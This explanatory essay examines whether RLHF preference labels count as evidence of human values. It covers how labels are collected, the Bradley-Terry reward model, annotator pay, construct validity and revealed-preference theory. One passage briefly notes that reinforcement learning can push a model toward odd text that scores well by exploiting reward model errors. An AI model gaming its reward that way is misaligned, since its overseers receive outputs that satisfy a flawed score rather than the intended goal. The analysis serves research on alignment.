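# Crowdsourced preference labels as evidence about what people value

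## How preference labels are made and what they are used to show

A preference label is a record that a person picked one AI model's answer over another, or gave an answer a score. A company usually pays this person, called an annotator, by the hour or by the task. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gather from a few hundred to more than a million of these labels, mainly to train models but also to compare them. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards the answers that a statistical model predicts annotators will favour.

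Technical papers usually call the resulting datasets "human preferences", and some speak of "human values". An annotator supplies a choice between particular pieces of text during a particular task, which is narrower than either term suggests.

### From a prompt to a trained model

PRISM is a public dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries gave feedback on answers from 21 language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses one of its comparisons as a running example. Two models were asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

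For training, that choice becomes a row containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The row doesn't include the reason for the choice, so it is the same whether the participant knew that Zuma left office in 2018, liked the full sentence, or liked the note of caution.

Companies collect preference labels in different ways. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is among the best documented cases. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the labels were made. Most of the prompts were requests that customers had typed into earlier versions of the model. For each prompt, an annotator followed the company's written instructions to rank between four and nine answers. A ranking gives a comparison for every pair of answers, so ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The ranking data covered about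 33,000 prompts.

In Anthropic's study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), annotators wrote the prompts themselves. They chatted with a model that offered two answers at every turn, and the conversation continued from the answer they chose. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the team discarded comparisons at the weakest level and weighted the rest equally. In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and then chose the *more harmful* of its two answers, so a choice in that part of the data is a judgement that the answer is bad.

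The developer next fits a reward model to the rows. This is typically a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score for a given prompt and answer. Fitting adjusts the model until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels were used in the fitting, and 69.6% of the choices of other annotators. For Meta's Llama 2, accuracy depended heavily on how clear the choice was. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices that annotators had marked "significantly better", but only 54.7% of those they had marked as negligibly better or unsure, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

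In the last stage, the language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without this penalty, training can lead the model to produce odd text that scores well because of errors in the reward model. No annotator takes part in this stage, so the annotators' earlier choices affect the language model only through the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler alternative that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but it uses the same formula to connect choices with scores.

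### The Bradley-Terry model

That formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry. It gives each answer a score, r, and makes the chance of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose annotators choose answer A over answer B 75% of the time, which means odds of three to one. The reward gap r_A − r_B is the logarithm of those odds, ln 3, or about 1.10. A gap of zero corresponds to a 50% choice rate, and a gap of 2.20 corresponds to 90%.

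To find the scores, the developer minimises the average of −ln P over all the labels, where P is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If three labels in four favour A, and the model predicts A with probability q, the average loss is −0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 0.75, so fitting recovers the choice rate. However, developers rarely observe a choice rate for a single pair. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor, to save money, so the reward model has to estimate the odds by pooling labels from many similar pairs.

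Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to every score leaves each predicted choice unchanged. The formula also places all answers to a prompt on a single scale. If annotators choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the two gaps of 1.10 add up to 2.20, and the formula predicts that they will choose A over C 90% of the time. If the real figure is 70%, no set of scores can reproduce all three rates. The formula also gives the same gap of 1.10 between A and B whether three-quarters of annotators always choose A or every annotator chooses A 75% of the time.

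Bai and colleagues tested the formula's forecasts by comparing predicted choice rates with actual ones on comparisons held out from fitting. A reward model fitted to helpfulness data alone came very close to the formula's curve, while one fitted to both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. So a reward score can predict these annotators' choices well, at least among answers like the ones they have already compared. Bai and colleagues found serious failures once training pushed scores much higher than those answers receive.

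### Who the annotators are, and how many labels they produce

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and selected them with a screening test. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveys the published documentation for six families of models and reports that 53% of these contractors lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, and that three quarters were under 35. Anthropic's annotators were US-based workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, and some workers from Upwork. When the team reviewed its early MTurk data, it found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of it.

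Other projects use specialists. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, out of a pool of 227. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators read pairs of long research reports in full. Their guidelines suggested 10 to 15 minutes a pair, and the researchers flagged and re-collected any comparison done in under three minutes. Some labels come from the general public, through a French government website where people compare two models without knowing which is which. The site had collected 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (2026).

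Low-end pay is a few cents a choice. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), researchers paid MTurk workers $1.45 for 20 two-way choices on market-related questions, which they expected to take ten minutes. That is about seven cents and thirty seconds a choice, or $8.70 an hour, compared with the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Large developers buy in bulk from vendors. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. This is the price to the buyer, not what annotators earn. Lambert also says that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models.

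Chalkidis puts the early company datasets at 50,000 to 200,000 pairs. Meta then collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. Image generation datasets have reached a similar scale, and HPDv3, which is cited in *PosterReward* (2026), contains 1.17 million. There are few figures for recent commercial models. Chalkidis found that OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention in their 2025 documentation how they use human-collected data, or whether they use any. Most of what outsiders know about the people behind commercial labels therefore dates from 2022 and 2023.

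### What labels are for in 2026

Developers now use two cheaper signals alongside human labels. One is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the choices, often following a list of written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The other is a reward that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. Checkable rewards don't cover tone, style or taste. In *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course, Lambert gives the example of choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where there is no correct answer and developers turn to preferences instead.

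*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers still rely heavily on RLHF. The companies do not publish how much of the feedback comes from people and how much from AI. A developer can run an RLHF stage without collecting any new human labels. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, took prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset but did not use its labels during training, and relied on an existing open reward model for all the scoring.

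Researchers tend to collect new human labels on questions that older datasets cover poorly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 821 usable judgements from 87 participants on how an assistant should use what it remembers about a person. The research-report project used its labels to learn grading criteria specific to each query.

The other large use of preference labels is evaluation. On Arena, a public website formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote. One release of its data covers about 140,000 comparisons between 52 models, and *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) uses it to learn which model suits which kind of prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula can rank whole models just as it scores single answers. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 75% win rate corresponds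 to a lead of about 190 points. Lambert reports that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of starting to sell comparisons to companies. Small sets of human labels also serve as a sanity check. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-experts compared 150 pairs of answers from a model before and after training, alongside four AI judges.

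### Three claims, from weakest to strongest

People who cite preference labels use them to support claims of quite different strength:

1. These annotators picked these answers.
2. People prefer answers of this kind.
3. People hold these values.

The South African example shows how much these claims differ. One participant picked GPT-4's answer over Flan-T5-XXL's, and an accurate record is enough to establish that. The claim that people prefer answers that are up to date and admit uncertainty extends this result to people who never took part and to answers that nobody compared. The claim that people value honesty is about what they treat as worth caring about and as a reason for choices across many situations, rather than about answers. Whether picks can measure that is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what its users say it captures.

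There is some evidence that the preferences generalise beyond the annotators who supplied the training labels. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators who had contributed nothing to training, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. Both groups came from the same vendors, so the result is evidence about similar workers but little evidence about the public. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

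Other texts move from annotators' preferences to human preferences or human values without comment. *Llama 2* describes annotators choosing between two outputs and calls the result "empirically sampled human preferences", though the sample consists of people whom Meta's vendors recruited. Bai and colleagues caption their first chart as a summary of "crowdworker preferences", and a heading two pages later reads "Alignment with Human Values". *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company Alibaba, says annotators rank answers "based on their preferences", while the opening of the same chapter says the output will be "in harmony with human values". The teaching text *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) likewise explains that "human annotators rank these answers" and that the method makes outputs "more aligned with human values". Even Liu and colleagues, who stress that the feedback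 is noisy and subjective, go from "noisy human preference data" in a caption to "aligning large language models with human values" in the next paragraph.

None of these passages gives an argument for inferring values from annotators' picks. "Human values" may be loose shorthand for a few product goals, and the Qwen2 report explains the phrase as making the model helpful, honest and harmless. Chalkidis calls "value" a "weasel word" that is often used to present narrow, service-oriented objectives as universal ones. The same survey found that most of the documentation it covered does not claim to represent human values. Anthropic and Alibaba were the exceptions, and Anthropic's later statements rest less on annotators' picks than on a written constitution that borrows from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

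## Construct validity and strength of evidence

Psychologists use questionnaires to infer attributes such as anxiety or intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. They call such an attribute a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A measurement has construct validity to the extent that it captures this attribute. For preference labels, the construct may be a preference for some kind of answer or, in the most ambitious use, a value such as honesty.

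Some uses of labels involve no construct. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who tests whether workers can manipulate blocks only to predict something else, such as job performance. Similarly, a developer who wants to forecast votes on Arena can check the forecasts against the votes. Construct validity becomes an issue when someone says that the votes show what people value, because there is no definitive record of people's values to check the votes against.

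### Reliability, agreement and predictive accuracy

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes an experienced New York teacher who received a score of 6 out of 100 from a statistical model of teaching quality one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is very unlikely to change that much in a year, so the score was unreliable.

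Researchers rarely check whether annotators give the same label when asked again later. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported such a check. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is one of the few projects to include one for preference labels. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% for choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% for "slightly better". If participants favoured one side of each pair and picked it with the same probability each time, a repeat rate of 68% would mean they picked that side 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

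A measure can be far more repeatable than this and still be invalid. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from US health care, where statistical models choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. Many of these models rank patients by the predicted cost of their care, as a stand-in for how much care they need. Cost is a repeatable measure because anyone who adds up the same bills gets the same total. But patients with poor access to care have smaller bills than equally ill patients with good access, and more years of bills would make the cost figure more precise without correcting this. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy.

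High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are valid. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can agree because they share a flawed assumption or misread the instructions in the same way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That annotator's labels will be consistent, but they measure informativeness. If every annotator reads the word that way, they will also agree with each other. Low agreement doesn't prove that labels are invalid either, since people with different tastes ought to pick different answers.

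A reward model's accuracy is the share of new labels that it predicts correctly. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of participants' strong preferences, which is close to the rate at which the retested participants repeated theirs. Some of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed considered annotations valid if they could train an accurate model on them. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this kind of success from predictive validity, which concerns whether a measurement predicts *other* things related to the construct. For example, measurements of height should help to predict weight, because taller people generally weigh more. A reward model that predicts new labels has only predicted more of the same measurement, so even perfect accuracy would not show what the labels measured.

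### Three accounts of what validity requires

Cronbach and Meehl thought that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable behaviour. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose further studies find that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, are highest among patients diagnosed with anxiety, and have almost no relation to social class or career aims. We would expect these results if the test measures anxiety, but not if it measures ambition.

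Anyone who says preference labels reflect how much people value honesty should first write down what else ought to be true if they do. Annotators who pick candid answers about medicine should tend to pick them about money. Groups known to differ in how much they value honesty should differ in their picks, and padding one of the answers with extra words should make little difference. Repeated failures of these predictions would count against the claim. Cronbach and Meehl warn that consistency within a test can be a bad sign. On one test of interpreting data, scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item said. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their measures against such a network of predictions, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

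Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlation isn't enough. Suppose that people who value honesty also tend to be patient readers, and that patient readers pick longer answers. Their picks would correlate with valuing honesty, and might fit much of the expected network, even though valuing honesty didn't cause them. On this account, a developer has to show that annotators have a lasting attribute of valuing honesty, and that an annotator who valued it less would have picked differently. The definition is hard to apply to reward scores, because they vary between answers, while values vary between people.

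A third approach ties validity to what people do with the results. Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it, rather than to the test. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) names two main threats. A measure may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it may pick up what Messick calls "excess reliable variance" from something else, including habits of responding. Such variance can be reliable because a habit that annotators share makes their labels more consistent. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned the approach into a procedure in which researchers set out the proposed use as an argument, with every step from the raw response to the decision, and then examine each step.

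The same labels can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. OpenAI's InstructGPT labels could justify releasing one model rather than another to similar customers, because that requires only that the customers' preferences resemble the annotators'. A claim about human values requires further inferences that the evidence for the release decision doesn't support.

These accounts disagree about what "valid" means, but they are easy to use together. Borsboom and colleagues state what must be true for a measure to be valid, a network of predictions is a way to test whether it is true, and Kane's procedure shows which claims need that evidence.

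### Measurement theory in machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to computer scientists who study fairness. They observed that computer scientists mostly test a model by its predictions on new data, while quantitative social scientists also test whether its outputs mean what they are supposed to mean. Their paper divides construct validity into seven aspects, which the table applies to labels meant to measure how much people value honesty.

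| Aspect | Question about the labels |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content validity | Do the labels cover what is relevant to valuing honesty, and only that? |
| Convergent validity | Do they correlate with established measures of the same value? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they correlate too strongly with something else, such as a liking for long answers? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related behaviour, such as whether the annotator owns up to mistakes? |
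| Hypothesis validity | Do they support what researchers already know about people who value honesty? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when developers train models on them? |

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, focus on what should happen before anyone collects data. They distinguish four levels. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which says what observable things the concept causes or consists of. Measurement instruments are the tools that produce the data, including annotation guidelines and rules for combining answers. The fourth level is the measurements themselves.

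In a typical RLHF project, "human values" is the background concept. The instruments are the written instructions, the comparison screen and the Bradley-Terry formula, and the measurements are labels and reward scores. An explicit definition of the concept is often missing. Alibaba's Qwen2 report narrows the concept to "helpful, honest and harmless", but it doesn't say which answers a person who values honesty would choose. Wallach and colleagues find that machine learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to an instrument. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular tests for stereotyping in language models, relied on crowdworkers without a precise definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to use their own, possibly contradictory, ideas of what one is.

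Wallach and colleagues write about measuring properties of AI systems, but a claim about values concerns the annotators. Harvey and colleagues extend the framework to annotation in general, explicitly including the task of choosing the better of two AI answers.

### How strongly labels support a hypothesis

Asking whether labels are "evidence of values" leaves out what the alternative is. Labels support one hypothesis over another to the extent that the first made them more probable. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

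likelihood ratio = P(labels | hypothesis 1) / P(labels | hypothesis 2)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on hypothesis 1 after seeing the labels are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose answer A admits uncertainty and answer B does not, and ten people each pick one. Under hypothesis 1, each person picks A with probability 0.7. Under hypothesis 2, the probability is 0.5. Each pick of A multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of hypothesis 1 by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each pick of B multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If seven people pick A, the ratio is 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.3, so someone who thought the hypotheses equally likely should now give hypothesis 1 a probability of about 69%. If 70 people in 100 pick A, the ratio is about 3,700, and the same person should be nearly certain of hypothesis 1. Large datasets are therefore very effective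 for deciding between hypotheses of this kind.

Both of those hypotheses concern how often people pick A. That people value honesty is a hypothesis about why they pick it. Suppose A is also the longer answer, and that a shared habit of favouring longer answers would by itself lead 70% of people to pick A. The comparison is now between two explanations that each predict 70%:

(0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰) / (0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰) = 1

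Even with a million labels, the likelihood ratio between the value and the habit is still 1. The figure of 3,700 is evidence against random choice, but it supports the value and the habit equally. Reliability, agreement and predictive accuracy don't separate them either, because annotators with a steady habit will repeat their choices, agree with one another and be easy for a reward model to predict.

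*Measurement and Fairness* describes the same problem in terms of error. If the errors in measuring a person's height are random and average zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. But on dating websites both men and women overstate their height, so averaging a million profiles would give a precise figure that is too high. Similarly, collecting more labels cancels out annotators' slips of attention but not a habit they share.

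Good evidence shows that annotators tend to choose longer answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly annotators' choices were associated with different traits of the answers. Greater verbosity had a positive score in all three datasets it compared: 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general Arena data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several earlier studies with the same finding. However, the size of the effect varies. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%.

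A preference for length can be more than a habit. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites research that explains it partly by the amount of information in an answer, which a careful reader could reasonably want. Length is a good example of what Messick called the "tricky and contentious" question of what counts as irrelevant to a construct. The ratio of 1 holds only to the extent that the two explanations predict the same picks.

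To tell whether people value honesty or just habitually pick longer answers, researchers need pairs on which the two explanations predict different picks. Suppose the candid answer is the shorter one, and 70% of people would pick it if the honesty explanation is right, but only 30% if the length explanation is. If seven people in ten pick it, the likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is (0.7/0.3)⁷ × (0.3/0.7)³, or about 30. Those ten labels give stronger evidence for one explanation over the other than a million labels from pairs on which both predict the same picks.

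The *BiasReducer* (2026) dataset consists of Arena votes in which the voter chose the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. These votes show that people sometimes go against the habit of choosing longer answers. They can't show how often, because the dataset includes only pairs where they did. A fair test would select pairs by their length and candour without looking at the votes.

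Real hypotheses also don't predict exact figures. "People value honesty" doesn't imply that 70% will pick A, any more than it implies 60% or 90%, and an explanation that would fit any result gets little support from the one observed. Even if the habit predicted 68% and the value predicted 70%, a thousand labels with 700 for A would give a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5, and nobody can state either explanation precisely enough to use a two-point gap.

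### Five premises between a label and a value

Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions behind ordinary RLHF: people have preferences about the answers, the task captures those preferences, and combining labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They argue that researchers have worked hard on combining labels and neglected the question of whether the labels are preferences in the first place. A conclusion about values needs further assumptions. Written out in Kane's manner, the argument runs as follows:

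1. The annotator has an opinion about which answer is better.
2. The question elicits that opinion.
3. In answering, the annotator applies their own standard.
4. The annotators, and the answers they compared, stand for the population of people and answers that the conclusion is about.
5. The preference expresses a value.

Therefore, people in that population hold the value.

The claim that these annotators picked these answers requires none of the five premises. The claim that people prefer answers of this kind requires premises 1 to 4, and the claim that they hold certain values requires all five.

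A participant could give the same label even if one of the premises were false. If premise 1 is false, the PRISM participant who preferred GPT-4's answer about the South African president had no view and clicked on an answer anyway. Survey researchers call such a response a non-attitude. If premise 2 is false, the participant had a view, but the screen layout or a lack of time decided the choice. Premise 3 fails when an annotator on a company project picks the answer that the guidelines favour but personally prefers the other one. Premise 4 fails if the people who join such studies want different things from people who don't. If premise 5 is false, the PRISM participant may have preferred the answer only because it gave the president's correct name, which they needed for a quiz.

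Evidence for one premise may not support another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 51 of 75 choices, which is evidence that they weren't picking at random. That result is about 140 times as probable with a repeat rate of 68%, the rate that fits best, as with a rate of 50%, although the 75 choices came from ten people and so are not fully independent. For premise 3, the likelihood ratio is near 1, because someone who carefully applied a company's guidelines would repeat their choices too.

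Doubts about the premises also compound. If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A false premise wouldn't show that the conclusion is false. People may well value honesty even if a particular set of labels provides no evidence that they do.

The premises are more secure for some comparisons than for others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF tasks probably do capture stable preferences, particularly where one answer is clearly better. In the South African pair, for example, one answer named the wrong president. But almost everyone who asks a factual question wants the correct answer, whatever their values, so the choice reveals little about how people's values differ. Comparisons on contested moral or political questions could reveal much more, but Ghafouri and colleagues think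 annotators are least likely to have settled opinions on those questions.

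## Revealed preference, stated preference and the paid choice

Writers on AI sometimes describe preference labels in terms from economics. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, says developers work out how AI systems should behave from people's "revealed preferences". In economics, a revealed preference is one inferred from a choice whose consequences the chooser receives, such as a shopper's purchase of coffee. A stated preference is one a person reports without having to live with the option, as when a shopper tells a survey-taker whether they would buy a new brand. A preference label fits neither description well, because the annotator does choose between two answers but never has to use the one chosen.

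### Inferring preferences from purchases

Paul Samuelson introduced the revealed preference approach in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). Economists of the time explained purchases by utility, which nobody knew how to measure. Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that relied only on what people buy at what prices. Its main condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a person who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another never buys the second bundle when they could have afforded the first.

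Suppose coffee costs $2 a cup and tea costs $1, and a shopper spends $10 on four coffees and two teas. Two coffees and five teas would have cost $9, so the shopper passed up a bundle they could afford. Then the prices swap, and the shopper spends $12 on two coffees and five teas, although four coffees and two teas would have cost only $8. No fixed ranking that places one bundle above the other can explain both purchases. If a shopper's purchases never conflict like this, even through a chain of several bundles, an economist can construct a ranking that fits them all.

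*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how economists use this result today. They choose a family of utility functions, fit it to observed choices, and use the fitted function to predict others. A developer who fits a reward model to annotators' picks does much the same thing. The technique therefore transfers easily from shoppers to annotators, but annotators, unlike shoppers, don't pay for or consume what they pick.

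### Objections from Sen and Hausman

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, the economist Amartya Sen (1973) argued that even choices with real consequences can mislead observers about what people prefer. He discussed the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. Prisoners with a moral code against betraying each other may stay silent. An observer who infers their preferences from their choices would conclude that they don't much mind prison, but they mind it a great deal and are following a rule.

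Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. If another person's torture makes you feel sick and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and stopping it makes you feel better. Commitment is acting to stop the torture because you think it is wrong, even though it doesn't affect you personally. It can lead people to choose something that is worse for them. Economists nevertheless used a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices, and Sen questioned whether one ranking could represent all four.

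The labels used to train a reward model raise the same question, because an annotator might enjoy one answer, think a second would be better for the customer who asked, and pick a third because the company's guidelines favour it. A conscientious annotator who sets aside their own taste is acting from commitment in Sen's sense.

Choices can also depend on which other options are on offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple but would take an apple if there were also an orange. Her choice between an apple and nothing changes when the orange appears, which violates a standard condition of consistency, yet her behaviour makes sense. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims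 or norms. This affects OpenAI's InstructGPT data, where each ranking of several answers was split into pairwise comparisons. Treating those comparisons like choices between two answers assumes that the annotator would have ordered each pair the same way without seeing the other answers.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a different objection, about belief. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he called the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommended that economists abandon it. People choose based on what they want and what they think their options are, so a choice shows a preference only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about what Sam will choose to eat next.

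The argument applies to factual answers. In the South African example, two participants who both wanted the correct president would have given opposite labels if they held different beliefs about who was in office. One who thought Jacob Zuma was still president would have picked "Jacob Zuma", and one who knew about Cyril Ramaphosa would have picked the other answer.

### The defence of revealed preference

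Many economists accept that choices depend on mental states but don't think economics needs to describe them. On their view, saying that someone prefers coffee to tea summarises a pattern in their choices. The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends this view in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). Thoma concedes that economists need to know about beliefs, but only to describe the options. For example, if an economist describes the option Sam chose as "what Sam took to be avocado cream", Sam's preference can still be just a pattern of choice.

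Beck explains that, under the proposal, the description of an option should fit the person's beliefs and include any feature that would change the choice if the person believed the option had it. Beck objects that these features are simply the ones the person's preferences respond to. An economist who has to identify them is therefore already investigating what motivates the person.

Thoma also has an argument that doesn't depend on settling that point. Suppose someone drinks coffee on ordinary mornings but tea before important meetings, because coffee makes them nervous. To predict these choices, an economist needs preferences over detailed options such as "tea on a meeting day". The drinker may never have formed such a preference, and may simply like the taste of coffee and want to stay calm. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends recording the patterns in people's choices first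 and then asking which mental states best explain them. Insisting from the start that the fitted preferences are mental states could make those explanations harder to find.

In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) argues that an explanation can work by unifying many cases, without naming a cause. This is a reply to the complaint that a pattern of choices can't explain the choices in it. Dietrich and List take the opposing side in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. They argue that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, as electrons are, and that treating them this way fits the best scientific practice.

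Neither view of preferences helps much in using preference labels as evidence of values. If preferences are just patterns in choices, it is easy to show that annotators prefer longer answers, but this means only that they tend to pick longer answers in tasks of this kind. If preferences are mental states, the same claim means more, but it requires evidence about what the annotators believed. Thoma's approach also leaves the step from pattern to mental state for further research.

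The economist Timur Kuran makes a similar point about public behaviour in *Private and Public Preferences*. A person who joins a riot against the government reveals that they would rather riot than not, which is a truism. This doesn't show that they want a change of government, since they may have joined only to avoid the danger of staying out. Likewise, an annotator who clicks on answer A reveals that they would rather click on A than on B, all things considered, including the instructions, the time available and the hope of more work.

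### Asking people instead: the Exxon Valdez

Economists also need to value things that nobody buys, such as an unpolluted coastline. One method is contingent valuation, in which survey respondents read about a change and how they would pay for it, then say whether they would accept a given price.

The method became famous after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Alaska commissioned a study by Richard Carson, Robert Mitchell and colleagues (1992), whose interviewers visited about 1,000 households across the United States. They described a programme of escort ships that would prevent another such spill over the next ten years, and asked whether the household would vote for it if it meant paying a one-off tax of a stated amount. The median household was willing to pay about $31. Multiplying this by roughly 91 million households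 valued the damage at $2.8 billion, most of it to people who would never visit the area. Exxon had by then settled with the state and federal governments for about $1 billion, so no court ruled on the estimate.

Exxon paid for research on the method's weaknesses. In the best-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If the answers had reflected how much people valued the birds, the average should have been considerably higher for a hundred times as many. Critics suspected that respondents were expressing general support for a good cause and picking a sum that seemed suitable.

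The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys could be used to assess damages. The panel concluded in its 1993 report that they were reliable enough to give a court a starting point if researchers followed strict rules. The panel said researchers should interview a random sample in person, frame the question as a vote on a specific tax, remind people of their budget and of other uses for the money, and check that answers respond to the size of the benefit. It also recommended giving people an explicit option not to answer.

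In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), the economist Jerry Hausman, who is not the philosopher discussed above, listed three lasting problems. People overstate what they would pay, they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers respond too little to how much of the good is on offer. He preferred to rely on experts. Carson replied in the same journal issue that answers to well-designed surveys usually do respond to quantity when tested, and that leaving out a value often amounts to setting it at zero. Timothy Haab and colleagues (2013) accused Jerry Hausman of reading the evidence selectively. The bird experiment shows that a survey can produce stable averages that don't measure what its designers intended, but not that every survey does.

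### How much people overstate

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the offer is real. Experimenters measure it by asking two groups how much they would pay for the same good and requiring only one group to pay. If the average offer is $15 in the group that doesn't have to pay and $10 in the group that does, the ratio of hypothetical to real offers is 1.5.

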